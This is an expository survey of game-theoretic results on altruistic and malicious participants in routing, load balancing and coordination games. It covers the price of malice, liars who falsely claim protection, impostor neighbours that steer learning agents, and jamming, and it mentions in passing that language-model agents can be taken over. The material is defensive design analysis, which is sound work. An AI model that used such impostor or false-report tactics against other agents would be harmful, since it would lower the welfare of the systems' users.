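Weaker guarantees are still possible. For series-parallel networks (links joined end to end or side by side), Bonifaci and colleagues cite Swamy's bound of 1 + 1/β. They prove that in any network where all trips share a start and a destination, Largest Latency First stays within (n − 1)(m + 1/β) times the optimum, where n is the number of junctions and m the number of links. This bound is far too loose for planning. With four junctions, five links and half the traffic under control (β = 1/2), it allows a result 21 times the optimum.

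Another of their results compares using a fleet to adding capacity. They adapt Scale by having the leader plan for more traffic than there is. Total delay is then no higher than the planner's total would be if traffic were 1 + √(1 − β) times as heavy, where β is the fleet's share of the traffic. This factor is 2 with no fleet and 1.5 when the fleet makes up three quarters of the traffic. In a common model of queues, raising capacity by the same factor lets partly selfish traffic do as well as the planner did on the original network.

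Even plain Scale does reasonably well if delays don't curve upward as traffic increases. When delays rise in a straight line, its average delay in any network is less than 12% above that of the best leader strategy.

Bonifaci and colleagues also contrast partial control with a result by Chen and Kempe, who showed that the ratio of total delay to the optimum is bounded in any network if every traveller gives the same small weight to other people's delay. No such bound exists if some travellers are completely selfish, even when the rest belong to a completely altruistic fleet.

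### How altruistic agents can add delay

A leader can fall far short of the optimum but need not make matters worse. Altruistic agents can make matters worse even on a simple network of three parallel roads. Hill and Brown give an example with two units of traffic, half of it autonomous. A long road always takes 2 units of time, a bridge takes time equal to the amount of traffic on it, and a lane always takes 1. People can use all three roads, but the autonomous vehicles can't use the lane.

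If the vehicles behave selfishly, they all take the bridge and the people take the lane. Every trip then takes 1, which is already the best possible result under the access rules.

Now the vehicles become altruistic. The marginal cost on the bridge is 2, the same as on the long road, so they are indifferent between the two and may or may not leave the bridge. To remove the tie, shorten the long road to 1.9. A vehicle that leaves the bridge now appears to save 0.1 in total delay. But as soon as some vehicles leave, the bridge is faster than the lane, and people switch to it until its load is back at 1. The marginal cost is then 2 again, so more vehicles leave. This continues until the vehicles are all on the long road and the people are all on the bridge:

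| | Vehicles' route | Vehicles' delay | People's route | People's delay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish vehicles | bridge | 1 | lane | 1 | 1 |
| Altruistic vehicles | long road | 1.9 | bridge | 1 | 1.45 |

Each vehicle has given up almost a full unit of time, and nobody has gained anything. Each vehicle's calculation would be correct if everyone else's choices were fixed, but people take any space that opens up. A leader would foresee this and keep the vehicles on the bridge.

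In Hill and Brown's own version, the long road takes 2 and total delay can rise from 2 to 3. If the bridge's delay is xᵈ and the long road takes 1 + d, total delay can rise from 2 to 2 + d. With d = 4, altruism can triple the average delay.

Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, works out how bad this can get. (A "nonatomic" game is one in which each participant is too small to affect delays alone.) The perversity index is the total delay with some altruistic traffic divided by the total delay if all the traffic were selfish, in the worst case over a class of networks. For series-parallel networks whose delays are polynomials of degree at most p, Brown proves that the index is exactly

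1 + p × (the smaller of the selfish share and the altruistic share)

The harm is therefore greatest at an even split, when the index is 1 + p/2. The bridge example shows why: the harm comes from swaps, in which a selfish person takes a place that an altruist gives up, and the number of swaps can't exceed the size of the smaller group. In the worst case, a swap moves the altruist from a road that takes 1 to one that takes 1 + p.

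For straight-line delays, the index reaches 1.5, above the price of anarchy of 4/3. It stays above 4/3 as long as each group has more than a third of the traffic. With delays of degree 4, the power in a formula that road engineers commonly use, the index can reach 3, compared with a price of anarchy of about 2.15. Partial altruism is "worse than complete selfishness" in the sense that its worst case is worse, which doesn't mean that a typical network would do better with selfish vehicles.

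Brown adds that the comparison holds for any mix of the two groups if delays rise steeply enough with traffic. But the steepness required soon becomes unrealistic. For a fleet with 10% of the traffic, Brown's formula gives delay polynomials of degree about 8,000.

Altruism doesn't hurt the selfish people in these examples. Brown's proof uses a result by Sekar and colleagues that altruism never raises the selfish group's total delay in series-parallel networks. Any harm therefore falls on the people who ride in the altruistic vehicles or own their cargo.

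### Why unequal access matters

Hill and Brown's later guarantee that altruists do no harm in series-parallel networks holds only if everyone can use every route. It doesn't conflict with Brown's results, because all of Brown's worst cases have three parallel roads, one of them closed to the altruists.

Opening the lane to the vehicles in the bridge example removes the harm. Each vehicle in the lane adds 1 to the total travel time, so the altruistic vehicles take it, the people take the bridge, and the average trip takes 1, as it did when the vehicles were selfish. The fleet still doesn't help, because it is exactly at Sharma and Williamson's threshold. If it grew to 60% of the traffic, too few people would be left to make the bridge as slow as the lane, and the average would fall to 0.92.

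Besides equal access, Hill and Brown require the network to be "Braess-resistant", which means that every route one could trace on the map is open. Their example of what can go wrong has two units of traffic and a midpoint. On each side of the midpoint, travellers choose between a busy road, whose delay equals its load, and a steady road, which always takes 1. A detour that avoids the midpoint takes 3. A turn restriction at the midpoint stops anyone from taking both steady roads.

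If all the traffic is selfish, half of it takes a busy road and then a steady one, the other half does the reverse, and every trip takes 2. If half of the traffic is altruistic instead, the selfish half takes both busy roads, and its trips still take 2. For an altruist, any route that uses one busy road has a marginal cost of 2 + 1 = 3, which is no better than the detour. The altruists can therefore end up on the detour, which raises the average trip time to 2.5. Without the turn restriction, they would take the two steady roads, and the average would be 2 again.

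### Checking a particular network

Most city street networks are not series-parallel, so Hill and Brown's theorem doesn't apply to them, and we can learn little about any one city from Brown's worst cases. Yi and Wei start from a given network that everyone can use and ask how altruistic vehicles would affect it. They again assume delays of the form kxᵖ + b, with the same power p for every link.

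Altruistic vehicles can't make things worse if no route carries more human drivers than it did when all the traffic was human. In that case, the vehicles have replaced human drivers without pushing the remaining drivers onto other routes. Yi and Wei show that this condition always holds when the network is a chain of junctions with parallel roads between each one and the next. If all routes take the same time when empty, the vehicles make no difference, as with the attack that doubled a server's delay.

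Their test for harm applies to small fleets when delays rise linearly with traffic. The designer starts from the equilibrium of all-human traffic and finds the route with the lowest marginal cost. If human drivers don't use that route, the first altruistic vehicles will all go there. The designer then compares the extra time a vehicle spends on this slower route with the change in everyone else's travel time after the human drivers have rerouted, which is usually a saving. Total delay rises if the vehicle loses more time than everyone else saves. The test also assumes that only one route has the lowest marginal cost, that every unused route is strictly slower than those in use, and that the used routes are different enough for the equations to have a single solution.

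Yi and Wei test this on a version of the network from Braess's paradox with an extra direct road from start to finish. In their first set of delays, total delay falls overall as the autonomous share grows, with some flat stretches where human drivers cancel out the vehicles' moves. They then change the direct road's delay to 18.3 plus its load. When all drivers are human, each trip takes 13.89, so they avoid the direct road. But altruistic vehicles choose it because its marginal cost is 18.3, lower than the 18.78 minimum among the routes in use.

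Each of these vehicles increases its own delay by 4.41 and, once the human drivers have readjusted, reduces everyone else's combined delay by 4.38. Total delay therefore rises until about 5% of the traffic is autonomous, when it is up by less than 0.1%. A network can meet the conditions for harm with almost no harm occurring, so it is worth calculating the size of the effect before giving up on altruistic vehicles.

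Central control alone would not prevent the harm. Yi and Wei prove that a central controller and independent altruistic vehicles reach the same equilibria, but their proof assumes that the controller and the human drivers choose at the same time. A controller that takes the drivers' current choices as given makes the same mistake as the individual vehicles. To avoid it, the controller has to choose first and plan for how the drivers will respond.

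Altruism can also fail outside traffic. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) studies large populations in which each member either cooperates or defects. It proves that altruists can reduce total welfare only if welfare is a convex function of the share who cooperate, which means welfare can be lowest at an intermediate share. In one example, welfare is 20 if everyone defects and 21 if everyone cooperates, but about 16 if 47% cooperate. At that minimum, one member's switch has no effect on welfare, so an altruist has no reason to switch. A population with enough altruists can therefore be stuck there, with welfare about 20% lower than if everyone defected. But this equilibrium is fragile, because if slightly more people cooperated, every altruist would want to join them. The altruistic vehicles on the 1.9 road can't escape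 this way, since theirs is the only equilibrium.

### Choosing a rule for the fleet

A designer needs to study the network before choosing a rule for the fleet. Yi and Wei cite Brown and Marden's proof that a rule chosen without knowledge of the network can't reduce total delay on some networks without increasing it on others. So the designer should start by listing which roads or servers the fleet can use, which ones people can use, and which combinations are closed.

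If everyone can use every road and the network is series-parallel with no closed combinations, the designer can let each agent choose by marginal cost. The agents then don't need to forecast how people will respond, and the main concern is whether the fleet is large enough to matter. If people can use a road that the fleet can't, the designer should check whether they would leave that road to fill the space that altruistic agents give up.

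If they would, the designer can open the road to the fleet, plan the fleet's routes as a leader, or let the agents be selfish. In the bridge example, each of these keeps the average trip at 1. Planning as a leader requires the most knowledge, because the designer has to predict people's reactions. Selfish agents need to know only the current delays, but the designer then gives up any improvement the fleet could have made.

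## How much harm can malicious participants do?

An attacker who joins the system competes for its resources like any other user, whereas Brown's attacker slowed a server from outside. The harm depends on how much of the load the attacker controls and which resources it may use. On parallel servers whose delays rise linearly with load, malicious jobs do no more harm than the same number of selfish jobs. Malicious participants can do far more harm when one participant can occupy many resources at once, or when people's safety depends on what their neighbours claim to have done.

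### Three measures of harm

In *Equilibria for networks with malicious users*, Karakostas and Viglas compared the social cost at equilibrium with the cost under central coordination when some users are malicious. The ratio of these costs combines the effects of selfishness and malice, which later measures are meant to separate.

Moscibroda and colleagues defined the price of malice. They divide the cost of the worst equilibrium with b malicious participants by the lowest possible cost without any, then divide the result by the ordinary price of anarchy. A value of 1 means malice made no difference, and a value below 1 means it helped. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, object that the worst cases with and without malicious participants may come from different networks, so the ratio may not describe any real system.

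Their own price of malice compares a network with itself. If a small fraction ε of the traffic turns malicious and the delay of everyone else rises from D(0) to D(ε), the price is the limit of

[D(ε) − D(0)] / [ε × D(0)]

as ε shrinks to zero. A price of 3 means that when 1% of the traffic turns malicious, everyone else's delay rises by about 3%. Here, 0 means no harm.

*The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan, 2009) replaces the selfish people with a planner who controls every job that isn't malicious. The paper's "cost of malice" is the planner's average delay in equilibrium divided by the lowest average delay possible without malice. This measure suits a designer whose agents handle all the legitimate jobs.

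These measures can disagree about the same system. Suppose a malicious player controls half of the jobs shared between the steady server (delay 1) and the variable server (delay equal to its load). If selfish people own the other half, all the jobs end up on the variable server and wait 1, as they did when everyone was selfish. If a planner owns the other half, the malicious jobs still go to the variable server, and the planner does best by putting a quarter of all jobs on each server. The variable server's delay is then 0.75, and the planner's average delay is 0.875, compared with 0.75 without malice, so the cost of malice is 7/6. Malice slows the planner but not the selfish people, because their own choices had already raised the delay to 1.

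### Lying about protection

Moscibroda and colleagues apply their measure to the earlier anti-virus game. If an infection costs L, an owner whose computer is in an unprotected cluster of k of the n computers expects to lose Lk/n. The software costs 1, so owners tolerate clusters of up to n/L computers, which is five in the example with 100 computers and L = 20.

Suppose these computers form a grid of 20 columns with five computers each, and every second column is protected. This is an equilibrium because each unprotected owner has an expected loss of 1, the same as the price of the software, while a protected owner who gave up the software would join a cluster of at least six computers and expect to lose more than 1. The total cost is 50 for software plus 50 in expected infections. A planner could install the same 50 copies in a checkerboard pattern, which would isolate every unprotected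 computer and reduce the total to 60.

Now some owners in the protected columns are malicious and only pretend to have the software. Each one connects the unprotected columns on either side. If nobody suspects them, the other owners see no reason to change their choices:

| Malicious owners | Largest cluster | Total cost to the other owners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 1 | 11 | 111 |
| 3 | 23 | 169 |
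| 9 | 59 | 631 |

The harm grows roughly with the square of the number of liars, because each one brings more owners into the cluster and raises the risk for those already in it. In general, Moscibroda and colleagues show that the price of malice grows in proportion to 1 + b²/L + b³/(sL), where b is the number of liars and s is the number of selfish owners. Once b reaches about L/2, the liars can join all the unprotected computers into one cluster, and the price of malice levels off at a value proportional to L.

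Liars can also stop a system from settling down. On a chain of computers with every fifth one protected, a malicious owner at a protected position announces that it has removed its software. Its neighbours now appear to be in a cluster of nine unprotected computers, so one of them installs the software. The liar then claims to be protected again, and the neighbour removes its software because it seems unnecessary. The liar can repeat this forever. One liar can't destabilise a network in which every computer is connected to every other, but two can destabilise any network.

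### The fear factor

People who know about the liars may make choices that lower their total cost. If owners know only the number of liars and plan for their own worst case, a single liar in the grid makes an unprotected column of five too risky, since the liar might connect it to the next one. The owners can settle into a pattern in which the middle computer of each such column also has the software, leaving unprotected clusters of two. The 99 honest owners then pay 59 for software and have expected infection losses of 18.4. Their total cost is 77.4, compared with 100 for the owners in the equilibrium without a liar.

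Moscibroda and colleagues call this gain the fear factor and define it as the inverse of the price of malice. They prove that it can't exceed 48/√π, or about 27, in this game, but they don't show that the gain can come close to that limit. More fear isn't always better. With five or more known liars in the example, every honest owner buys the software and pays 1, as in the bad equilibrium without liars.

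The result relies on people being extremely cautious. Babaioff and colleagues point out that each person acts as if all the malicious participants were attacking them personally. Moscibroda and colleagues themselves expect that people would cooperate less if they knew roughly where the liars were.

Malice can also discourage people from protecting themselves. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (Janus, Skomra and Dziubiński, 2018) studies owners who value their connections to others as well as their own survival. An attacker who knows which participants are lying chooses where the infection starts. An owner may then see no point in protection, because the attack could still cut off most of the computers that made the network worth joining.

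Their remedy is to design the network's links so that a core of computers all connect to each other and each has an equal number of outer computers attached. Suppose protection costs 5 and each member of a connected group of x computers gets a benefit of x. The owner of a core computer with five outer ones is guaranteed a benefit of at least 6 by protecting it, whatever the other owners do, so the owner pays for protection. In a network of 600 computers with a core of 100, one liar can bring down at most its own group of six. The network's total value, minus the cost of protection, stays within 2% of the best that any design could guarantee. Janus and colleagues prove that this gap shrinks toward zero as the network grows, for any fixed number of liars, as long as the network's value doesn't rise too steeply with its size.

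### A planner against a malicious player

Chakrabarty and colleagues study a game in which one unit of jobs shares several parallel servers. The malicious player controls a share μ of the jobs and the planner controls the rest. The planner wants to minimize the total delay of its own jobs, and the malicious player wants to maximize it. The delay on server i is aᵢ times its load plus a constant bᵢ.

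If the planner has yᵢ jobs on a server, each malicious job there adds aᵢyᵢ to the planner's total delay. The malicious player therefore does most harm by using only the servers where aᵢyᵢ is largest. It might seem that this would take a different placement from the one selfish users would choose, but the proof shows that a selfish placement works just as well:

1. The malicious player places its jobs as selfish users would if they had the servers to themselves, with xᵢ on server i. The servers it uses then have the lowest values of aᵢxᵢ + bᵢ.
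2. The planner responds by making its marginal cost, 2aᵢyᵢ + aᵢxᵢ + bᵢ, equal on all the servers it uses.
3. Where aᵢxᵢ + bᵢ is lowest, aᵢyᵢ must be highest. The malicious jobs are already where they do the most harm, so neither side can gain by moving.

Since one side's loss is the other's gain, the planner loses the same amount in every equilibrium of this game. The malicious player therefore can't do more harm than a group of selfish users with the same number of jobs.

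This also limits the planner's loss. In the equilibrium where all jobs are selfish, each job waits some time T, at most 4/3 of the optimum on these servers. Wherever the malicious jobs go, they leave enough room for the planner to place its own jobs so that no server it uses carries more load than in that equilibrium. The planner's jobs then wait at most T, so the cost of malice is at most 4/3. The same bound holds for selfish people if the malicious jobs stay put, because selfish people would move into that room themselves.

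A tighter bound applies when μ is below 2/3. The planner can apply the Scale strategy to the best placement for a system without malice, which has loads yᵢ* and average delay C. If the malicious player attacks server 1, the planner's average delay is

(1 − μ)C + μ(a₁y₁* + b₁y₁* + b₂y₂* + …)

Because marginal costs are equal in the original placement, the second bracket is at most 3C/2, so the average is at most (1 + μ/2)C. If 10% of the jobs are malicious, the planner loses at most 5%.

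Scaling down the optimum proves the bound but can be a poor defence. Suppose one server always has a delay of 1 and the other has a delay of Mx, where x is its load and M is large. With M = 100, the best placement without malice puts 0.5% of the jobs on the second server, for an average delay of 0.9975. If 20% of the jobs are malicious and the planner scales this placement down, the malicious player sends all its jobs to the second server. The planner's jobs there each have a delay of 20.4, which raises the planner's average to about 1.097, or 10% above the optimum. If the planner avoids the second server, its average is 1, only 0.25% above the optimum. As M grows, the planner's average delay approaches 1 + μ/2 times the optimum if it scales down, but approaches the optimum if it avoids the second server.

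### Where the guarantee fails

The argument depends on delays growing linearly with load. Babaioff and colleagues give an example with two servers whose delays are the square of their load, where a group of selfish people and a malicious player each have one unit of jobs. The malicious player does the most damage by putting all its jobs on whichever server has more people, but those people then want to move to the other server. No fixed placement satisfies both sides, so the game has no pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises).

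An equilibrium still exists in which the malicious player picks a server at random and the people split evenly. Half the time a person shares a server with all the malicious jobs and waits 1.5² = 2.25, and otherwise they wait 0.5² = 0.25. The average is 1.25, compared with 1 if all the jobs were selfish. The malicious jobs now do more harm than selfish ones would because people can't tell in advance which server to avoid. Babaioff and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which only the malicious player randomises exists whenever delays are continuous. If no delay curve bends upward, a pure equilibrium exists too.

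Malicious traffic can do much more harm if it can use many resources on one trip. In another of their networks, people choose among m parallel roads, while extra links let a malicious driver use all of them in turn. The price of malice is d(m − 1), where d is the percentage by which a road's delay rises when its load rises by 1%. With ten roads whose delay equals their load, making 1% of the traffic malicious slows everyone else by 9%.

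A planner can't avoid this harm either. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that adding one path through all the parallel links makes the cost of malice proportional to the number of links. If the links are identical and each link's delay equals its load, the planner's best option is to spread its traffic evenly. The cost of malice is then 1 + μ(m − 1), where μ is the malicious share of traffic and m is the number of links. With 100 links and 10% malicious traffic, the planner's delay is 10.9 times the optimum. A designer should therefore check both how many requests an attacker could send and whether a single request can occupy many servers.

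Malicious traffic can help the people it is trying to harm. Babaioff and colleagues call this the "windfall of malice" and demonstrate it on a network similar to the one in Braess's paradox. At first, everyone takes a central route and each trip takes 1.5 units of time. The malicious traffic then winds through every central link that can become congested. Some selfish drivers move to side roads in response, which relieves the links that the others share. When delays rise linearly with traffic, turning 9% of the traffic malicious cuts everyone else's trip to 1.485. The attacker makes this mistake because it takes other people's routes as given, as the altruistic vehicles did in the bridge example. An attacker that planned ahead would avoid it, so a designer can't count on the windfall.

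### When nobody knows who is malicious

In *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008), each participant is malicious with a known probability and selfish otherwise, and only that participant knows which. "Bayesian" refers to games in which people act on probabilities about each other's hidden characteristics. Unlike the cautious computer owners, selfish participants minimize their expected delay. There are finitely many participants, each large enough to affect the others.

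This uncertainty makes behaviour harder to predict. Even if delays are proportional to load and each participant uses one server, a pure equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete even when only one participant might be malicious. The answer is simple if all servers are identical, everyone can use any of them, and everyone is malicious with the same positive probability. A pure equilibrium then exists only if that probability is at most 1/2 and the number of servers is two or divides the number of participants evenly.

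The possible harm grows in proportion to Δ, the expected number of malicious participants. Gairing proves that, with straight-line delays and equal probabilities, delay in the worst equilibrium can reach at least (Δ + 2) times the optimum without malice, and at most (Δ + (3 + √(5 + 4Δ))/2) times. With five expected attackers, the worst case is therefore between 7 and 9 times the optimum, compared with 2.5 times when everyone is selfish. In the network that gives the lower bound, each malicious participant can again occupy every resource at once.

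A small chance that participants are malicious can also reduce delay. In Gairing's example, three participants each choose between a route with two resources and a route with three. If all are selfish, they can get stuck on the longer routes with a delay of 5 each, because switching alone would also result in a delay of 5. If they all took the shorter routes, each would have a delay of 2. Now suppose each participant has a 1% chance of being malicious and using all six resources. This adds the same expected delay to every resource, so staying on a three-resource route becomes slightly worse than switching to a two-resource one. Every selfish participant then takes a short route and has an expected delay of 2.04. The gain is large only because the bad equilibrium depended on an exact tie.

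In some systems, the harm is limited even without an equilibrium. In *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2007) allow any number of Byzantine participants and assume only that ordinary participants learn over time to do about as well as if they had stuck with the best single choice. In one game, sellers choose where to set up their stalls, and each customer buys from the first seller they meet. With 100 customers and five sellers, an equal share is 20 sales, and a seller who learns in this way averages at least about 12.5 sales whatever the other sellers do.

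Blum and colleagues also study games in which an extra participant never reduces the total value, such as one where internet providers decide which cities to serve. In these games, the total value stays at least half the best total the ordinary participants could achieve on their own. But this total includes whatever the Byzantine participants produce, so customers may have service while the honest providers lose income. Congestion doesn't fit this description, because extra traffic slows everyone else. Blum and colleagues note that in some games Byzantine participants can do unlimited damage.

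## How can an attacker turn the agents' own rules against them?

Besides competing with people for resources or misleading them, an attacker can mislead the designer's agents without breaking into them or changing their programs. An agent that follows its rule exactly may still do what the attacker wants if the attacker feeds it false information or hides what the other agents are doing.

### Giving each agent its own objective

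Brown's schedulers all minimized the same average delay. Engineers often use a more general method called utility design. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) describes it as two separate choices. The designer first gives each agent a payoff function, or "utility", that scores its options, then picks a learning rule by which each agent tries to raise its own payoff. If the payoffs are well chosen, the group behaves well with nobody in charge.

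In one of their examples, vehicles choose targets. Suppose two drones can each search site A, worth 1, or site B, worth 0.6, and a drone finds the target at its site half the time. One drone at A has an expected value of 0.5. A second drone at A would add only 0.25, because the first would often have found the target anyway. The second drone would add 0.3 at B, so it should go there.

The drones can work this out themselves if each one's payoff is its marginal contribution, the amount its presence adds to the total value. This is the counterpart of choosing by marginal cost. Paccagnan and colleagues report that, in problems of this kind, every equilibrium under this payoff achieves at least half of the best possible value, regardless of what the targets are and which ones each drone can reach.

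### Why a little randomness helps

Agents that always pick their best option can get stuck. If everyone uses an inferior radio channel, no agent gains by switching alone, so they all stay there. Log-linear learning avoids this by letting agents make occasional mistakes. At each step, one agent chosen at random reconsiders its action while the others keep theirs. It picks action a, which has payoff U(a), with probability

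exp(βU(a)) / [sum of exp(βU(a′)) over all its options a′]

Some researchers use the same formula to model human choice. The parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours higher payoffs. At β = 0 it chooses completely at random, and at high β it nearly always takes the best option. For the second drone, whose payoffs are 0.25 and 0.3, the chance of picking the worse site is 38% at β = 10 and 0.7% at β = 100.

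With marginal-contribution payoffs, when an agent changes its action, its payoff and the total value W change by the same amount. If two joint actions differ only in one agent's choice and have total values W₁ and W₂, that agent is exp(β(W₂ − W₁)) times as likely to move from the first to the second as to move back, so over time the system spends that many times longer in the second. The share of time the system spends in any joint action is therefore proportional to exp(βW). As β grows, the system spends nearly all its time in the joint action with the highest W.

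This argument holds only if each agent's payoff tracks the true total. If an attacker changes what the agents perceive, their payoffs no longer track that total, and the same learning rule leads them to a different joint action.

### Posing as a friendly neighbour

In *Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems*, Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017) study agents on a network who gain by matching their neighbours. Each agent picks one of two conventions, x or y. A pair of neighbours who both pick x get 1 + α each, a pair who both pick y get 1 each, and a mismatched pair get nothing. Since α is positive, everyone does best if all agents use x, and log-linear learning leads them to that outcome on any network.

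The attacker wants all n agents to choose y. It connects to k of them and poses as an extra neighbour who always chooses y, which adds 1 to each target's payoff for choosing y.

Three agents in a ring are enough to show the effect. If the attacker permanently targets one of them, log-linear learning settles on the joint choice with the highest score, where the score counts each matching link once and adds 1 if the target plays y:

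| Joint choice | Score | With α = 0.25 | With α = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All play x | 3(1 + α) | 3.75 | 4.125 |
| Only the target plays y | (1 + α) + 1 | 2.25 | 2.375 |
| The target and one other play y | 1 + 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All play y | 3 + 1 | 4 | 4 |

When α is 0.25, a single impostor leads all three agents to choose y, including the two it never contacts, but when α is 0.375, they choose x. The threshold is α = 1/3. In a ring of n agents with k fixed, evenly spaced impostors, the threshold is k/n.

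An impostor that jumps to a random agent at every step is often more effective. At high β, an agent accepts a payoff loss of c with a probability of about exp(−βc), so the outcome depends on how much the first agent to abandon each convention has to lose:

- If all play x, an agent that switches to y loses two matches worth 1 + α each and gains 1 from the impostor, for a net loss of 1 + 2α. The rest can then follow at no cost, since an agent with one neighbour on y gets 2 from choosing y whenever the impostor is next to it, and only 1 + α from x.
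- If all play y, an agent that switches to x while the impostor is elsewhere loses 2. The others can again follow at no cost.

The agents end up on y if 1 + 2α is less than 2, that is, if α is below 1/2. The randomly moving impostor therefore succeeds on the three-agent ring with α = 0.375, where the fixed one fails. Brown and colleagues confirmed this by calculating the long-run behaviour directly.

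On any network, the threshold is the same for any number of random impostors from one to n − 1, as long as they don't cover every agent. Adding more only speeds up the change.

The most dangerous attacker sees every agent's current choice and moves its impostors accordingly. With two, it can guard both sides of an agent that has just switched back to x. A neighbour that follows then loses 1 − α, and the threshold rises to 2/3. With three, the attacker can guard both ends of any stretch of x and still have one impostor to attack it. On a ring of ten agents, the attacker can move everyone to y if α is below these values:

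| Impostors | Fixed targets | Random targets | Targets chosen at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Three well-directed impostors are thus as powerful as nine fixed ones. The thresholds also limit the damage, because moving everyone from x to y reduces the group's total payoff by a fraction α/(1 + α). On this ring, one fixed impostor can succeed only when the loss is below 9%, while three that follow the agents' choices can cause a loss of up to 47%.

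Extra links protect a network against fixed impostors. Brown and colleagues prove that the threshold on α for k fixed impostors is at most k divided by the number of links. Ten agents all linked to one another have 45 links, so a single fixed impostor can succeed only if α is below about 0.02.

All these thresholds describe the very long run, but an operator may care more about what happens early on. In simulations of the ten-agent ring with β = 2, one randomly moving impostor took nearly 100 times as long to bring all the agents to y when α was 0.6 as when it was 0.4. When α was large and impostors were few, an attacker that chose its targets at each step did this at least ten times faster than the other kinds of attacker.

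### Knowing the network or changing targets

An attacker who only wants to do damage can do more by splitting the group between the two conventions than by moving everyone to y. In *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games*, Paarporn, Canty and colleagues (2019) let impostors promote either convention, which allows the attacker to create such a split. Links between the two camps then yield no payoff.

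Suppose α is 0.5 on a very large ring. If everyone plays y, the agents get two thirds of the best possible total. The worst pattern an attacker can maintain has five agents on y, then two on x, repeated around the ring. Of every seven links, four are worth 1, one is worth 1.5 and two are worth nothing. They add up to 5.5, which is 52% of the best possible total of 10.5.

The attacker has to know how the agents are connected to maintain this pattern. If it can also change targets as the agents respond, it needs impostors next to 2/7 of them, or about 29%. If its targets are fixed, it needs impostors next to 6/7 of them, or about 86%.

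Paarporn and colleagues also compare an attacker who knows the network but can't change targets with one who can change targets but doesn't know the network. On large rings, the attacker who can change targets does more damage when the fraction of agents it can influence is below α, and the one who knows the network does more damage when that fraction is above α. A designer who expects a weak attacker should therefore worry more about how quickly an impostor can switch targets than about keeping the network map secret. Limiting how often an agent accepts new neighbours might help.

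Denser rings are safer here too. If each agent is linked to the two nearest agents on each side, an attacker who doesn't know the network can do no damage once α reaches 1/2. With three on each side, α only has to reach 1/3.

### Exaggerating the better option

A designer can also make it harder for an impostor to lure agents away from x by having them value a match on x above its true payoff. Paarporn, Alizadeh and Marden (2019) work out the downside of this in *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games*. The true advantage of x is α, but the designer programs the agents to act as if it were g.

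They consider two attacks. In a broad attack, every agent gets one impostor neighbour, which promotes either x or y. In a focused attack, the attacker takes over some agents completely, as can happen to language-model agents, and fixes their choices for good. The risk is the largest fraction of the achievable total payoff that the attack can destroy on any connected network of three or more agents. When g is at least α, the risks are

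- broad attack: 1 − [k/(k + 1)]/(1 + α) if g is above (k − 1)/k and at most k/(k + 1), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on; 1 − 1/(1 + α) if g is between 1 and 1.5; and zero if g is above 1.5
- focused attack: 1 − (1 + α)/(1 + g)

If the true advantage is 0.25, the designer can choose among settings such as these:

| Programmed advantage g | Risk from broad attack | Risk from focused attack |
|---|---|---|
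| 0.25 (the true value) | 60% | 0% |
| just above 0.5 | 47% | 17% |
| 1 | 20% | 37.5% |
| just above 1.5 | 0% | 50% |

The figure of 1.5 comes from a line of three agents, joined by two links, with three impostors promoting y. The agents score 2 + 3 = 5 if they all choose y and 2(1 + g) if they all choose x, so x wins only if g is above 1.5. Larger networks have more links per impostor and are easier to protect.

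Focused attacks are a risk because an agent that exaggerates the value of x can choose x when y would be better. An agent with two neighbours fixed on x and five fixed on y should choose y, for a true payoff of 5 on its side of the links. But with g just above 1.5, it values each x neighbour at slightly more than 2.5, for a total of slightly more than 5, so it chooses x, whose true payoff is only 2 × 1.25 = 2.5.

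If no attack comes and every agent is free to choose, the exaggeration does no harm, since all-x was the best outcome anyway. But some agents may be unable to use x for reasons unrelated to an attack, such as old equipment that supports only one format, and the exaggeration then does the same harm as it would in a focused attack. So the designer has to know whether every agent can use x.

Choosing g at random improves the trade-off. Suppose the designer uses the true value of 0.25 half the time and a value just above 1.5 otherwise, and the attacker has to act without knowing which. The expected risk is at most 30% from a broad attack and about 25% from a focused one. A fixed value of g with the same risk from a focused attack would leave a 40% risk from a broad one.

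### When agents can't see each other

An attacker who can't pose as a neighbour may still be able to jam the agents' communications. The standard test is a covering problem, in which each agent picks a site and the group gets the value of each picked site once, no matter how many agents pick it.

With marginal-contribution payoffs and full communication, every equilibrium is worth at least half of the optimum, and some are worth only half. Suppose one patrol can cover site A or site B, each worth 1, and a second patrol can cover only A or a site worth almost nothing. If the first patrol chooses A, it has no reason to move to B, and the second patrol can add almost nothing, so the total is about 1 instead of 2.

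Jamming does much more harm if a jammed agent acts as though the others weren't there. Suppose ten patrols can each reach a main site worth 1, and each also has a site of its own worth 0.99. When they can see each other, one covers the main site and the rest cover their own. When they are all jammed, all ten go to the main site, and the group gets 1 out of a possible 9.91. *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (Seaton and Brown, 2021) reports from earlier work that, in general, the group's guaranteed share of the best possible total falls to 1/(k + 1) when k agents are jammed. It falls to 1/n when all n agents are jammed.

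Better payoffs can't prevent this. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) looks for the payoffs with the best guarantee on any given communication network. With full communication, the best design guarantees about 63% of the optimum in covering problems. If even one agent can't see one other agent, no design can guarantee more than 50%, however large the group. If k of the n agents can't see anyone, but the others can still see them, the best possible guarantee is 1/(k + 1) or 1/n, whichever is larger, and marginal-contribution payoffs achieve it.

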